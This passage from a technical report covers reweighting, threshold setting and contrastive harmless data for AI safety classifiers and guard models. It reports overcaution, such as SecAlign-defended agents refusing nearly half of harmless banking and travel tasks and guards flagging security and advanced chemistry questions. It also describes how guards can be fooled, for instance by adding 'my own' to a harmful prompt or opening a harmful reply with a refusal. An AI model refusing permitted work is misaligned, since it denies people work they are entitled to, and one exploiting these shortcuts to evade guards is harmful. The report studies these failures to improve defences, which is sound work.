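A weight of 19.4 is thus equivalent to reducing the margin by about 3, which hardly matters once margins have grown into the hundreds. If the loss falls like 1/*z* instead, the same weight is equivalent to dividing the margin by 19.4, which matters however large the margin is. On image datasets, the slower-falling loss with weights beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9% in test accuracy. In the theoretical case that Wang and colleagues analyse, the weights that work are roughly the cube of the imbalance. If one class is ten times as common as the other, the rarer class needs a weight of about 1,000, not the 10 that would match the population ratio.

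There are simpler remedies. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Stopping training early also preserves the effect. But the strength of the penalty or the length of training then partly determines how much the weights count, and there is no obvious way to choose either for that purpose. Discarding examples from one class changed the network's behaviour even where weighting had not. This is realistic with plenty of data, but matching the population in the worked example would leave a single harmful reply.

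Developers who fine-tune a guard model for a few passes would probably still see an effect from reweighting the data. No published study seems to have tracked how long that effect lasts in a current guard model.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Importance weights need the population's proportions. Another family of methods avoids this by dividing the training data into groups and minimising the loss of whichever group does worst:

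worst-group loss = the highest average loss over groups 1 to K

The rule "engaged means unsafe" misclassifies only 5% of the red-team set, but that includes every harmless answer. Training that minimises average error therefore penalises the rule only lightly, while training that minimises error on the worst group gives it the maximum penalty.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, describe a common version called Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation). At each step, it multiplies a group's weight by an exponential of that group's current loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1:

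new weight of group k ∝ old weight × exp(ν × loss of group k)

The number ν sets how fast the weights change. With ν = 1, three equally weighted groups, and losses of 1 for harmless answers and 0 for the other two groups, the weight of the harmless answers rises from 33% to 58% after one update and to 79% after two. Their weight grows more slowly as the classifier improves on them.

Group DRO requires the developer to know which groups matter and to have examples of each, so it doesn't help with an empty cell either. It also doesn't distinguish a group that is hard because the classifier relies on a shortcut from one that is hard because its labels are wrong. If annotators disagree about medical advice, for instance, Group DRO may put most of the weight on the examples they disagree about.

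The effect of Group DRO can also fade, as the effect of fixed weights does. Zhai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, sufficiently wide networks reach nearly the same solution with ordinary training, importance weights or Group DRO. In their example of the simpler linear case, which used six images of handwritten digits (five zeros and a one), all three methods converged to the same parameters. Regularisation can prevent this, but only if it is strong enough to make the model fit its training data significantly worse. They conclude that progress requires either methods that don't reweight or new loss functions designed for reweighting, which is compatible with the results of Wang and colleagues.

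### Reweighting data for safety evaluators

Anthropic's researchers tried weighting when they trained preference models on comparisons about helpfulness and comparisons from red teaming. Bai and colleagues used the total loss

loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

with λ set to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% for the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, and by 1.5% for the largest, with 52 billion. As with the proportions of the two kinds of data, size made the models less sensitive, perhaps because larger ones are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

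The small loss for the largest model is reassuring about helpfulness on ordinary requests, but we learn little from it about harmless answers to sensitive questions, because λ multiplies every red-teaming comparison by the same number. If refusals win most of those comparisons, they win the same share at any λ. Anthropic also changed proportions when it partly fixed its over-cautious assistants, using a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

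Fomin tested seven repairs on classifiers for malicious prompts, measuring each by leaving out one dataset at a time. The table shows how much each repair changed the average result, in percentage points.

| Repair | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Train against a second classifier that tries to name the source dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in activation space that best identify datasets | −1.75 |
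| Weight examples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight them by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Switch off 22 shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B only) | +0.7 |

These changes are all small compared with the 8.4-point gap in AUC that Fomin found for Llama-3.1-8B, though the comparison is loose because the changes appear to be in accuracy rather than AUC. The averages also hide large gains and losses on individual datasets. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21 points on LLMail, a collection of injections in emails, and lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent, a collection of instructions hidden in the output of software tools.

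The failure of the three reweighting schemes is unsurprising. Weighting by inverse size gives every dataset the same total weight, but an equal mixture need not be any closer to the held-out dataset. True importance weights would require the held-out dataset's proportions, which are unavailable for an unseen source. If its prompts resemble nothing in the other datasets, there are no similar examples to upweight, and no weights would work. Fomin's classifiers were logistic regressions with L2 regularisation, so the failure is unlikely to be explained by the effect of the weights fading during long training. Fomin did not test Group DRO.

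### A threshold set on harmless traffic

A threshold turns scores into decisions. If a false alarm costs C_FP and a miss costs C_FN, the cheapest policy is to flag a case when

P(harm) > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

A team that considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm should flag anything with a risk above about 2%. This only works if the classifier's probabilities are accurate for the population it is used on, and they are not if it learned the odds of harm from red-team data.

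A safer method is to set the threshold by counting false positives on harmless traffic from the product itself. The team scores a sample of this traffic and picks the threshold that only, say, 0.1% of it exceeds. Only the order of the scores matters, so they don't have to be accurate probabilities. The data is also easy to collect, because almost all real traffic is harmless and an unlabelled random sample is often enough. If 0.5% of all traffic exceeds the threshold, the false positive rate cannot be much above 0.5%. Measuring very low rates requires large samples. If a classifier flags none of 3,000 harmless conversations, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at the 95% confidence level.

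A threshold chosen on some datasets can be badly wrong for another. In Fomin's tests, which left out one dataset at a time, the best threshold for the left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Qwen3Guard has only two settings, a strict mode that counts controversial cases as unsafe and a loose mode that counts them as safe. Switching the largest version from strict to loose raised its F1 score on the ToxicChat prompts from 68.9 to 82.8 but lowered it on the Aegis prompts from 91.4 to 76.0. The Qwen team reports an average of 90.0 over seven English prompt benchmarks, choosing the better mode for each. With either mode fixed, the published scores average about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of an older guard, PolyGuard. An operator who has to choose one mode in advance should expect an average closer to 86 than to 90.

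Raising the threshold can also make a classifier miss many more attacks. At the default threshold of 0.5, Fomin's classifier flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts and caught 71% of jailbreaks and 79% of attempts to extract a password. With the threshold raised so that it flagged only 0.4% of harmless prompts, it caught 20% of the jailbreaks and 12% of the extraction attempts.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind describes this kind of choice for a system in use. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They separated harmless data into ordinary use, including random coding and chat traffic, and security requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how hackers carried out the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax.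 Security experts curated and labelled the short examples of the second kind.

They scored each probe by a weighted average of its error rates:

weighted error = sum of (weight × error rate) / sum of weights

The weight was 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 2 for false alarms on look-alike requests, and 5 for missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues had given missed attacks a weight of 1 in an earlier version of the work, but raised it because the probes missed so many. The table shows error rates in percent for the probe design they selected, under both weights for missed attacks, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same requests.

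| Test set | Probe, miss weight 5 | Probe, miss weight 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Harmless, wrongly flagged* | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary requests with very long inputs | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Look-alike requests | 6.7 | 2.0 | 14.1 |
| Look-alike conversations | 11.5 | 1.6 | 19.7 |
| *Attacks, missed* | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6 | 16.7 | 8.6 |
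| Attacks in very long inputs | 3.0 | 10.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | 26.3 | 39.4 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4 | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories by a model | 42.5 | 69.6 | 20.7 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 5 roughly halved the share of short attacks missed and more than tripled the false alarms on both ordinary coding and look-alike requests. The look-alike figures are imprecise, since the published percentages are consistent with sets of only 149 requests and 61 conversations. At those sizes, 11.5% would be seven of the 61 conversations.

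The weights apply to error rates, not to individual errors. Harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks, so one percentage point of false alarms involves far more requests than one point of misses. Weighting false alarms at 50 and misses at 5 therefore doesn't make one false alarm ten times as bad as one miss. If 0.2% of requests were attacks, these weights would treat one missed attack as equal to about 50 false alarms. At 0.04%, the figure would be about 250.

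Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold on separate validation data, which contained ordinary requests and short attacks but no look-alikes, so the weight of 2 affected only the test score. They accept occasional false alarms on look-alikes in exchange for almost never flagging ordinary use. That may be reasonable for the product as a whole, but most of the false alarms fall on people who work in security. If one request in 1,000 were a look-alike, flagging 6.7% of them would add less than 0.01 percentage points to the overall false positive rate, so monitoring that rate alone would not reveal the problem.

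A system can also use two thresholds, where the probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a more expensive model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. But the second model has its own selection effects, and in these tests Flash flagged look-alike requests about twice as often as the probe did.

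## Training on harmless examples that resemble attacks

Reweighting can't make up for examples that are missing from the training set, but a developer can collect them. Suppose the team with the invented set of 10,000 red-team replies adds 3,000 harmless answers to questions on sensitive subjects. The harmful share of replies that engage falls from 87.5% to 50%, and the rule "engaged means unsafe" falls from 95% to 73% accuracy on the training set. A classifier that relies on the rule can therefore reduce its training error much more than before by learning what makes an answer harmful.

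Weighting the original 500 harmless answers by seven would produce the same totals, but 3,000 new ones can cover questions that no attacker asked. The new mix still doesn't match the population, where 0.2% of engaging replies are harmful, so the team needs to set a threshold using real traffic. Unlike a threshold, the new data can change which of two replies scores higher.

### Four kinds of harmless data

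Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones are called contrastive benign data, or hard negatives. There are several kinds, each weakening a different false signal. The invented examples below all concern email accounts.

| Kind | Harmless example | Harmful counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary harmless data | "How do I add a signature to my emails?" | none |
| Look-alike prompt | "What are the best hacks for an overflowing inbox?" | "Hack into this inbox for me." |
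| Minimal pair | "I don't know the password to my email account. How do I get in?" | "I don't know the password to my wife's email account. How do I get in?" |
| Harmless reply to a sensitive prompt | Asked how people break into email accounts, the assistant explains that many thieves reuse leaked passwords. | Asked the same question, the assistant writes a fake login page. |

Ordinary data keeps an evaluator from flagging everyday conversation, but does little to stop it from flagging the word "hack", which may still appear only in attacks. Look-alike prompts add harmless examples of the word, but usually in settings unrelated to crime, so they teach the evaluator little about real questions on break-ins.

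In a set made up entirely of minimal pairs, every feature that the two halves share occurs equally often under both labels, so only the detail that differs predicts the label. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators wrote edited copies of this kind for their hate-speech data. However, the edits can introduce new patterns. If the writers always make a prompt harmless by adding "my own", the evaluator can learn that "my own" means safe, and an attacker can then add those words to a harmful prompt.

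None of these prompts addresses the engagement problem, because they come without replies to judge. To address it, an evaluator needs training on harmless answers, ideally alongside harmful answers to the same question.

### From identity terms to FalseReject

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier that gave harmless statements such as "I am a gay man" high scores for toxicity. It was trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where the word "gay" appeared in about 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. They added passages from Wikipedia articles that mentioned gay people and other identity groups, which they assumed were not toxic, until the terms for these groups no longer predicted toxicity. This reduced the bias without making the classifier worse overall. However, the added text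 was encyclopaedia prose, so these harmless examples differed in style from the comments.

XSTest applies the same idea to language models. It contains 250 handwritten harmless prompts, many with a word that suggests harm, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. It is a test set with no training data. OR-Bench's rewritten prompts are also meant for testing, although some developers now train on them.

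WildJailbreak (2024) contains harmful and harmless requests that a language model rewrote using jailbreak tactics taken from real conversations, so attack formats such as role-play and elaborate framing appear under both labels. The dataset has about 262,000 training prompts with replies and a small test set.

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also provides about 15,000 prompts with replies for training and 1,100 prompts for testing, across 44 categories of harm. One model extracted people, places, objects and concepts from toxic prompts. A second model used these to write a prompt meant to look unsafe but be harmless, and a third judged whether it was harmless. The prompt then went to a pool of assistants, and it entered the dataset if at least one refused it and a final check found it both sensitive and harmless. Otherwise, the second model tried again using the feedback.

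The procedure selects difficult prompts. A fixed group of assistants refused 40% of the FalseReject prompts on average, compared with 12% for XSTest and 6% for OR-Bench. This difficulty makes the prompts efficient for training, but the refusal rates on FalseReject and OR-Bench do not show how often assistants refuse in ordinary use. People checked only the test prompts, keeping those that an assistant could answer safely given enough context, while the training prompts were labelled harmless based on language models' judgement.

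### Current guards on XSTest

Recent guards raise few false alarms on XSTest. Most of the figures below come from two papers, Karne's *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) and Islam, Alam and Surdeanu's *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026). The second presents LR-GUARD, a guard that weighs a safe and an unsafe reading of each prompt internally. LR-GUARD learned from ARBITER, an earlier guard that writes both readings out.

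| Guard | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged (%) | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard | 0.0 | Karne |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.4 | Karne |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.6 | Karne |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 4.0 | Karne |
| LR-GUARD | 4.0 | Islam and colleagues |
| ARBITER | 4.8 | Islam and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 6.8 | implied by the precision and recall in Islam and colleagues |

Each prompt accounts for 0.4 percentage points, so the range is 0 to 17 prompts. The two halves of the table aren't strictly comparable. Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. The precision and recall that Islam and colleagues list for Llama Guard 3 imply a rate of 3.2%, twice Karne's figure. When Karne loosened Qwen3Guard's threshold until it flagged 10% of the WildChat prompts, its rate on XSTest rose from 0.4% to 11.2%.

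A model that scores well on XSTest can still flag other kinds of harmless prompts. The version of LR-GUARD in the table, which Islam and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix, flagged 9% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts and 40% of the prompts that Aegis 2.0 labels safe. Some of that 40% must come from differences between WildGuardMix's and Aegis 2.0's definitions of harm, because a version trained on Aegis 2.0 flagged only 16% of the same prompts.

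The same two guards give a rough idea of what WildGuardMix's harmless attack-style prompts contribute. On WildGuardMix's test set, the guard trained on Aegis 2.0 flagged 17.9% of the harmless prompts, while the guard trained on WildGuardMix flagged 6.1%. They missed similar shares of the harmful prompts, 12.1% and 13.4% respectively. But each guard did better on the collection it was trained on, so familiarity with the source may explain much of the gap in harmless prompts flagged.

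### Training assistants on FalseReject

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several small base models on about 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 examples from FalseReject. They used two general datasets, one for ordinary assistants (Tulu 3) and one for models that reason at length before replying (OpenThoughts). These are the results for Llama 3 8B, in percent:

| Training data | StrongREJECT prompts handled safely | Hard OR-Bench prompts handled helpfully | FalseReject test prompts handled helpfully |
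| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3 | 99.4 | 44.6 | 57.4 |
| Tulu 3 and FalseReject | 99.7 | 64.7 | 98.8 |
| OpenThoughts | 38.3 | 98.3 | 97.3 |
| OpenThoughts and FalseReject | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The ordinary assistant gained 41 points on prompts from the pipeline that made the training data and 20 on OR-Bench, so about half of the gain carried over to prompts from elsewhere.

The last two rows are odd because the added prompts, which are all supposed to be harmless, raised safe handling of harmful prompts from 38% to 100%. The training replies probably explain this. Each follows a template: it names a safe and an unsafe reading of the request, answers the safe one, warns about the other, and ends by urging caution. The scoring counts such "safe partial compliance" as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts. A model that answered every sensitive prompt this way could therefore score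 100% in all three columns without telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

That may be acceptable behaviour for an assistant, but training an evaluator on this data alone would be risky, because the template occurs only in harmless replies. The evaluator might then classify a harmful reply as safe if it opened by distinguishing two readings and closed with a warning, much as the guards that Feng and colleagues tested classified harmful replies with an apology as safe.

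### A judge tested on misleading replies

HarmBench addressed this problem when training its classifier, the nearly unbiased judge in Souly and colleagues' comparison. It used hand-written templates to generate replies from 10 to 20 chat models and had GPT-4 label them. It then added the replies on which the classifier disagreed with GPT-4 to the training pool and retrained the classifier from scratch. It did this 15 times, so the pool gained both harmful and harmless replies that the current version had misclassified.

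They also built three sets of replies to catch judges that use shortcuts. In the first, a model refuses a harmful request and then fulfils it. The second pairs harmful requests with harmless replies from unrelated conversations, and the third pairs harmful requests with harmful replies to other requests. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Judge | Refuses, then complies | Harmless reply | Harmful, but off the request |
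| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search for refusal phrases | 45.2 | 28.2 | 35.2 |
| Llama Guard (first version) | 50.8 | 99.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4 with the prompt from PAIR | 89.0 | 100.0 | 78.7 |
| HarmBench classifier | 95.7 | 98.0 | 93.4 |

The phrase search labels most of the harmless replies as harmful because they contain no refusal. Llama Guard almost never makes that mistake, but it misclassifies about half of the replies that begin with a refusal. A single test of contrastive replies would have missed one of these faults. Nobody trained the classifier without the difficult examples for comparison, so their contribution is unknown. An unrelated harmless reply is also much easier to recognise than a harmless answer to the dangerous question itself.

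### Anthropic's list of permitted content

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the best-documented attempt to specify harmless data in advance. Anthropic wrote two lists, which it calls constitutions, and had a language model without safety training generate prompts and replies for every entry. The harmful list for one system covered the acquisition, production and use of chemical weapons. The harmless list had three parts:

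- harmless chemistry, such as the uses of common medicines or the chemistry of cooking
- harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as making a fake ID
- harmless subjects outside chemistry, such as gardening advice

The second part labels other crimes "harmless" because this guard's only job was to stop chemical weapons. The label keeps the guard from using general wrongdoing as a signal. The third part includes several whole categories that resemble harmful ones and seem to borrow their vocabulary from the harmful list: "purification of natural gas", "developing release systems for a computer program", and "increasing concentration when working".

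Anthropic also filtered accidental refusals out of the generated prompts and replies, so the harmless replies in this synthetic data were answers. Red-teaming data lacks harmless answers. For the first version of the system, Anthropic applied transformations such as translation, paraphrase and jailbreak formats to both harmful and harmless examples.

Anthropic deliberately made an exception for one format. It trained the classifier that reads prompts to block any attempt to set up a code or cipher with the assistant, whatever the message said, knowing that this would also block people who were only playing with ciphers. Akhi's detector had learned a similar rule by accident from 24 examples.

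To test the harmless list, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers without the data generated from it, but kept a fixed pool of general harmless text. Including the data improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. They give no false positive rates for this comparison, but they chose thresholds that kept the rate below a limit. A classifier that confuses chemistry homework with weapons needs a higher threshold to stay under that limit, so it misses more attacks. Leaving out any one of the three parts also reduced robustness, particularly for the classifier that reads replies, and no single part mattered most for both classifiers.

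Over-refusal fell a great deal between versions. An early prototype, which Anthropic tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The later chemical-weapons system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations, or about 19 conversations. Because these systems covered different harms, a fairer comparison is to the later method applied to the prototype's own list of harms, which had a false positive rate of about 1.7% on production traffic.

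Even that drop has several causes. Anthropic expanded the harmless list and also reset the thresholds, added training data and transformations, and changed the underlying model. In preliminary experiments, retraining with added harmless categories that an earlier version had over-refused reduced false positives. This is the most direct evidence that the list itself helps, though the paper gives no figures for it.

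The average also doesn't show which users are refused. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the classifiers blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that the assistant refused by itself. On chemistry questions from GPQA, a test written for graduate students and experts, the false positive rate was 26%, against 1.5% for the easier chemistry questions in MMLU. The harmless list stops at about high-school level, apart from some entries on industrial and analytical chemistry, so it may still have too few advanced questions. Sharma and colleagues favor the explanation that the classifier isn't capable enough to follow the questions, though both explanations could be true. Larger classifiers did generally make fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness.

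*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a flag rate of 0.05% on a month of production traffic ending on 1 January 2026. Its comparison with the 0.38% from 2025 overstates the progress, because the older figure was a rise in refusals from a chemistry-only system on a different sample. When Anthropic rebuilt a last-generation system and set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the system refused 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, slightly less than the final one. Most of the apparent sevenfold improvement must therefore come from thresholds and measurement, and the contribution of better harmless data is unknown.

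### When look-alikes create a new false signal

Karne's comparison of training sets is the clearest warning about contrastive data. Karne starts with 450 harmful requests and an existing guard, Qwen3Guard 8B, and trains versions of the guard on different examples. Each version's threshold is then reset so that it flags 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts. The main measure is recall, the share of harmful requests caught. Karne measures it on 105 new requests that the protected assistant would have answered, since catching a request the assistant would refuse anyway adds no protection.

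In some versions, a language model first rewrote the examples in three styles, from indirect to blunt. All figures are percentages, and those for the retrained versions are averages over three training runs.

| Training examples | Recall on requests that matter | Recall on 24 outside test sets | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | XSTest prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original guard) | 24 | 44 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
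| Harmful requests in original wording, ordinary harmless prompts | 42 | 46 | 0.2 | 13.7 |
| The same, plus 1,350 OR-Bench prompts | 4 | 33 | 0.0 | 9.6 |
| Harmful requests in three styles, ordinary harmless prompts | 98 | 64 | 16.1 | 11.2 |
| Harmful and harmless prompts in three styles | 89 | 55 | 1.1 | 9.4 |
| The same, plus harmless prompts with harm words and a penalty for drift | 88 | 52 | 1.1 | 4.8 |

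Adding OR-Bench, the standard remedy for over-refusal, cut recall from 42% to 4% and lowered the false positive rate on XSTest by only four points. The labels on the added prompts, all supposed to be harmless, may well have been right, but the prompts' style caused a problem. OR-Bench prompts tend to be indirect, while only 14 of the 647 harmful requests in Karne's full collection were indirect in their original wording. Almost all the indirect writing on sensitive subjects was therefore labeled harmless, and the guard learned to treat it as harmless.

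The extra prompts also doubled the training set, so each harmful request appeared six times instead of three. This repetition could lead the guard to memorise the requests, but it can't be the main cause. Adding OR-Bench to the version with both labels in three styles also doubled the set, and recall on the requests that mattered stayed at 91%. However, recall on the outside test sets fell from 55% to 44%, so even matched styles gave only partial protection.

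The fourth row shows the opposite problem. When only the examples labelled harmful were written indirectly, the guard flagged 16% of harmless prompts in that style. Karne writes that "a style that appears under one label only becomes a shortcut". Rewriting the harmless prompts in the same style reduced the rate to 1.1% and kept most of the recall.

Even with matched styles, training raised the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the guard flagged from 0.4% to 9.4%, because words associated with harm still occurred mostly in harmful requests. Adding 450 harmless requests with such words, again in three styles, lowered the rate to 6.8%. A penalty for scoring harmless examples differently from the original guard brought it to 4.8%.

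Keeping only the look-alikes would be a mistake. When Karne removed the ordinary prompts from the training data, leaving only harmless requests that contained harm words as harmless examples, false alarms on XSTest fell to 0.3%. This was the best result of any retrained version, so a comparison based on XSTest alone would have favored it. But the guard gave near-maximum scores to between 7% and 11% of ordinary prompts. Holding false alarms at 1% required a threshold of 0.9995, which reduced recall to 40%.

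Loosening the original guard's threshold does not match the improvement from matched styles. When the threshold is loose enough to flag 10% of ordinary prompts, the original guard's recall is only 68%, and it flags 11.2% of XSTest. The retrained guard reaches 89% recall with fewer false alarms on both sets of prompts.

The same procedure rewrote the training and test requests, so the guard may partly have learned to recognise the rewriter's prose. On Karne's outside test sets, which did not come from that rewriter, the gain over the original guard was 11 points instead of 65. The pattern also held for Llama Guard 3, but with more false positives. Matched styles raised its recall from 5% to 91% and its false positive rate on XSTest from 1.6% to 30%. Adding the extra harmless prompts and the penalty reduced that rate to 13%.

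### Both labels for every style, subject and degree of engagement

These results point to a condition that developers can check by counting. For any feature *z*, such as a writing style, a subject or a degree of engagement, let

r(z) = harmful examples with z / harmless examples with z

If r is zero or infinite for some value of *z*, the data contain no evidence against a false rule about that value. If r is about the same for every value, the feature by itself predicts nothing, and the evaluator has to use other information. With a few examples under each label, the evaluator can learn the correct rule, but if the imbalance is large, relying on the feature alone still improves its predictions on the training data.

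In Karne's second training set, r was very low for indirect writing and high for harm words. OR-Bench lowered r for indirect writing further. Prompts that lowered only r for harm words would have helped, but the collection's label, "harmless but often refused", did not distinguish between the two kinds of prompt. A team therefore needs to know how its look-alikes are written as well as whether they are harmless.

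Counts need to cover combinations of features as well as single features, because an evaluator can use both. Three styles, 20 subjects and three degrees of engagement (refusing, answering in part, answering in full) make 180 combinations, or 360 cells when each combination is split into harmful and harmless examples. At 50 examples per cell, the total is 18,000, well within the size of existing datasets. Some cells should stay empty, because a plain refusal is rarely harmful and a full answer to a request for a working nerve agent is never harmless.

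The hardest examples to obtain are often the most useful. Anthropic automatically generated extra training attacks for its first system, but left this source out of the chemical-weapons system because the "benign" examples it produced were too close to the harmful categories and made the labels noisy. Examples near the boundary teach the evaluator a great deal when labeled correctly, but mislabeled ones do damage. Leaving them all out avoids that damage but gives the evaluator no data on where the boundary lies. Having several experts label a small number of these examples seems better than generating thousands, although no study in this report compares the two.

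Paired data can satisfy the condition for the features people thought of but fail it for others. Developers train defended models on pairs of harmless and attacked inputs, so a text's subject shouldn't reveal whether it contains an attack. *The Autonomy Tax* tested such models as agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, on 97 harmless tasks such as banking and travel bookings. It examined the first step, when the agent had seen only its instructions and the task, and no outside text that could contain an attack.

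| Model | Valid first action (%) | Refused (%) | Malformed output (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, undefended | 96.9 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3 8B with StruQ | 22.7 | 8.2 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3 8B with SecAlign | 52.6 | 47.4 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B, undefended | 97.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Mistral 7B with StruQ | 23.7 | 5.2 | 71.1 |
| Mistral 7B with SecAlign | 53.6 | 46.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Meta SecAlign | 94.8 | 0.0 | 5.2 |

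The paper attributes all of these failures to shortcuts learned from the paired data. The SecAlign refusals fit this explanation, since they suggest that the models treated a list of tools or a request to act as suspicious in itself. SecAlign's behaviour on harmless texts also fits, because the false signal had narrowed from any trigger word to a trigger word in a security context. Malformed output is weaker evidence, since a model fine-tuned on plain questions and answers may instead have lost the ability to format tool calls.

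Meta's version of SecAlign largely avoided the problem. It completed 85.6% of the tasks, one percentage point below the undefended Llama 3 8B. The original SecAlign completed 63.9% on Llama 3 and 1% on Mistral. Meta's version gives outside text a separate role in the conversation, so the model can identify where untrusted text begins without relying on its wording. But it also uses a different base model and training, so the separate role may not be the reason for the improvement.
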